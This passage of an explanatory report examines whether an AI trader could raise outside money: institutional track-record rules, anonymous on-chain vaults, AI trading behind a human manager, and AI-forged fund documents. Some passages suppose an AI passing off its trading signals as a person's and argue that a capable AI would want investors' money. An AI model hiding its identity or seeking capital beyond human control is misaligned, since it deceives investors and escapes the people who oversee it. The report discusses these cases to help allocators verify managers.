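| Evaluation challenge | An identified customer | The firm | A share of profits on $400,000 of simulated money | Weeks |

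The estimate for institutions is the 15-month record that AIMA's investors wanted plus the seven and a half months a new manager typically takes to close an investment. An AI acting alone would struggle with the rest of the process because it has no managers for reviewers to meet or investigate.

The record might also stop applying before the review was over. Under CFA Institute's standards, a trader can take a record to a new firm only if the decision makers move too, and replacing one language model with another similarly changes the decision maker. Sina reports that even slight rewording of the instructions sharply changed how often the Alpha Arena models traded and how much they bet. A developer who keeps upgrading the AI may therefore never build a long record for any one version.

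A small private fund faces fewer questions because its adviser is usually below the SEC's registration threshold. Aethon, a New York fund that uses AI to generate trading signals, opened with $50 million (Knab 2026, *Aethon Fund launches with $50 million*). But a bank or broker will still want to identify whoever controls the account.

On-chain vaults are the easiest route for an AI acting alone, because software can control a blockchain address without proof of identity. People funded AI traders this way on DX Terminal Pro, putting an average of 1.4 ether into each of 3,505 vaults even though the agents had no long record. Only 16.2% of the vaults made a profit, but depositors as a group withdrew 92% of what they had put in, so a minority must have done much better than the median. A company had built that platform, however, and an unknown AI with its own vault would also have to attract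 attention, which few traders on copy-trading platforms manage.

Evaluation challenges offer an AI the least outside capital, because even a funded account at a firm such as FTMO is simulated.

### An AI behind a person

A willing person can supply almost everything an AI lacks. The German company Scalable Capital already lets customers trade through Claude and ChatGPT, according to Hong's *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (2026). Joel Rieger, a former software sales executive, connected an AI-built options strategy to his brokerage account and rebuilt it after it lost 25% of the money he gave it. He says it has since gained about 14% in 2026, according to iFeng's *散户的外挂来了？50岁男子让AI自动炒股，收益跑赢大盘* (2026).

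If Rieger wanted to start a fund, he could use his own name, accounts and brokerage records, and he would face the same questions as any other new manager. His broker could confirm that the returns were real. The AI would have influence over the money, but Rieger would legally control it and could switch the AI off or take the profits himself.

Investors risk investigating the wrong decision maker. If a manager simply passes on an AI's orders, a background check on the manager is little help in predicting how the fund will behave. Investors should ask which model chooses the trades, who can change its instructions, and who can stop it. They should also look for times when the manager overruled the AI, since a record that mixes the manager's and the AI's decisions may not show how well either would do alone.

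A person might follow an AI's trading signals believing that another person wrote them. The AI wouldn't have custody of the money, but it could influence how a lot of it is invested. Numerai avoids this deception by openly inviting predictions from AI agents, and it decides how to use them. A manager who relies on a signal supplier should know who or what the supplier is, and an allocator can test this by asking the manager to explain a recent losing trade.

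### Which evidence AI makes less reliable

Madoff's House 17 needed programmers, clerks and an IBM computer to keep its false records consistent. A language model could now do much of this work cheaply, so tidy, consistent documents are weaker evidence of real trading than they used to be.

| Evidence | What it rests on | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and audit reports from the manager | Documents | Much less reliable |
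| Questionnaires, emails and references the manager arranged | Conversation | Much less reliable |
| Statistical tests of reported returns | The manager's figures | Less reliable |
| A custodian's answer to an investor who contacted it independently | The custodian's books | Little change |
| The administrator's positions, taken directly from the broker | The broker's books | Little change |
| Balances at an address the manager has proved it controls | A public blockchain | Little change |

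Suppose that 2% of funds have invented their assets, and that reviewers check each fund's documents for contradictions. If 95% of honest funds pass but only half of the fraudulent ones do, a fund that passes has a 1.1% chance of being a fraud. If AI raises the fraudulent funds' pass rate to 95%, that chance is 2%, the same as before the check. These rates are hypothetical, but any check is uninformative if AI lets fraudulent funds pass it as often as honest ones do.

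Video calls have lost some of their value for the same reason. The founders of Crawford Ventures cancelled a call when an investor insisted on seeing their auditor, but an investor can no longer be sure that the face on a screen is real. The important part of that check is therefore to call the audit firm on a number found independently. Even then, the investor should ask about the firm's own records of the audit.

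AI does not give a dishonest manager access to a custodian's books. An accomplice, a hacked bank or a custodian that the manager owns could still give a false answer, as all three could before language models existed.

### False claims about AI trading

Some promoters have raised money by claiming to have an AI that trades. The SEC (2026) alleges that Nathan Fuller of Texas collected about $12.3 million from some 150 people, partly by telling them that AI-based bots would trade crypto for them. According to the complaint, the bots did not work as he described. He allegedly spent at least $6.2 million on himself, made about $5.5 million in Ponzi-like payments, and reassured investors with fake account statements and letters from phony organizations.

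BG Wealth claimed that its AI signals were 99.6% accurate, and Backward Hat called its trading "AI-driven". All three also allegedly promised extraordinary returns, and BG Wealth paid investors to recruit others. These cases show that claims of AI trading can accompany successful fundraising, but not how much money the claims added. Such claims may help by giving investors a reason to believe returns they would doubt from a human trader.

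Investors can check an AI's claimed trading record without understanding the AI, because real trades leave a trace at a broker or on a blockchain, whether a person or a program chose them.

### AI as a tool for checking

AI also makes some checks cheaper. Steward's agents read news, company filings and market data for five months, and the model calls cost $455. An allocator could probably use a model to compare every figure in a manager's documents for much less than the $12,500 that an outside review once cost. The comparison should reveal inconsistencies like the mismatched staff numbers in SBAI's guide. Someone with only a few hundred dollars to invest could use a model to look up an auditor's licence and search for regulators' warnings.

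An AI's trading record can also be easier to audit than a person's. Wang saved every reply from the models and replayed them all to check that the orders produced the reported returns. Feng and colleagues recorded each of Steward's decisions before anyone knew how it would turn out. An allocator could ask for logs like these, but a forged log can also be consistent, so the broker would still have to confirm the trades.

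Still, there seems to be little public evidence that an auditor, allocator or regulator has used a language model to catch an invented record. Rieger, who checks his own system every day, warns that AI often makes mistakes and answers confidently whether it is right or wrong. If a statement and its audit report are both forged, a model that compares them may find no discrepancy.

### How quickly money might come

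Situational Awareness raised nearly $1 billion in ten months, which is the best reason to expect that an AI could raise money quickly. Investors willing to back a fund on the strength of an essay might also back an AI that clearly traded better than people do. Such an AI would not need a long record. With a true Sharpe ratio of 3, it would typically reach a t-statistic of 2 in just over five months.

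An AI that traded well would also have good reason to want investors' money. Even if it doubled $100,000 every year, it would take ten years to reach $100 million on its own. Such an AI could exist despite the poor public results. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects people whose AI strategies work to keep quiet about them, ThinkAdvisor reports.

However, Situational Awareness's backers could meet Aschenbrenner and ask people they trusted about him. Numerai grew far more slowly, even though it was a real firm with a long record. Established quantitative managers told Hedgeweek that cheap AI tools had not removed the need for expensive data and infrastructure. One of them, Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management, said his team had collected live data for 20 years.

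Good results may not last, either. Chris Taylor, a researcher at a London trading firm, told Hedgeweek that signals developed with AI often greatly improve simulated results but add much less in live trading, even when researchers take care to avoid the usual errors. If many people use similar models, they may also make the same trades and compete away the profit.

Individuals have already funded AI traders within weeks, so an AI with a good record could probably attract small sums quickly. Institutions are likely to move much more slowly and to want a person who can answer their questions and take legal responsibility for the money.
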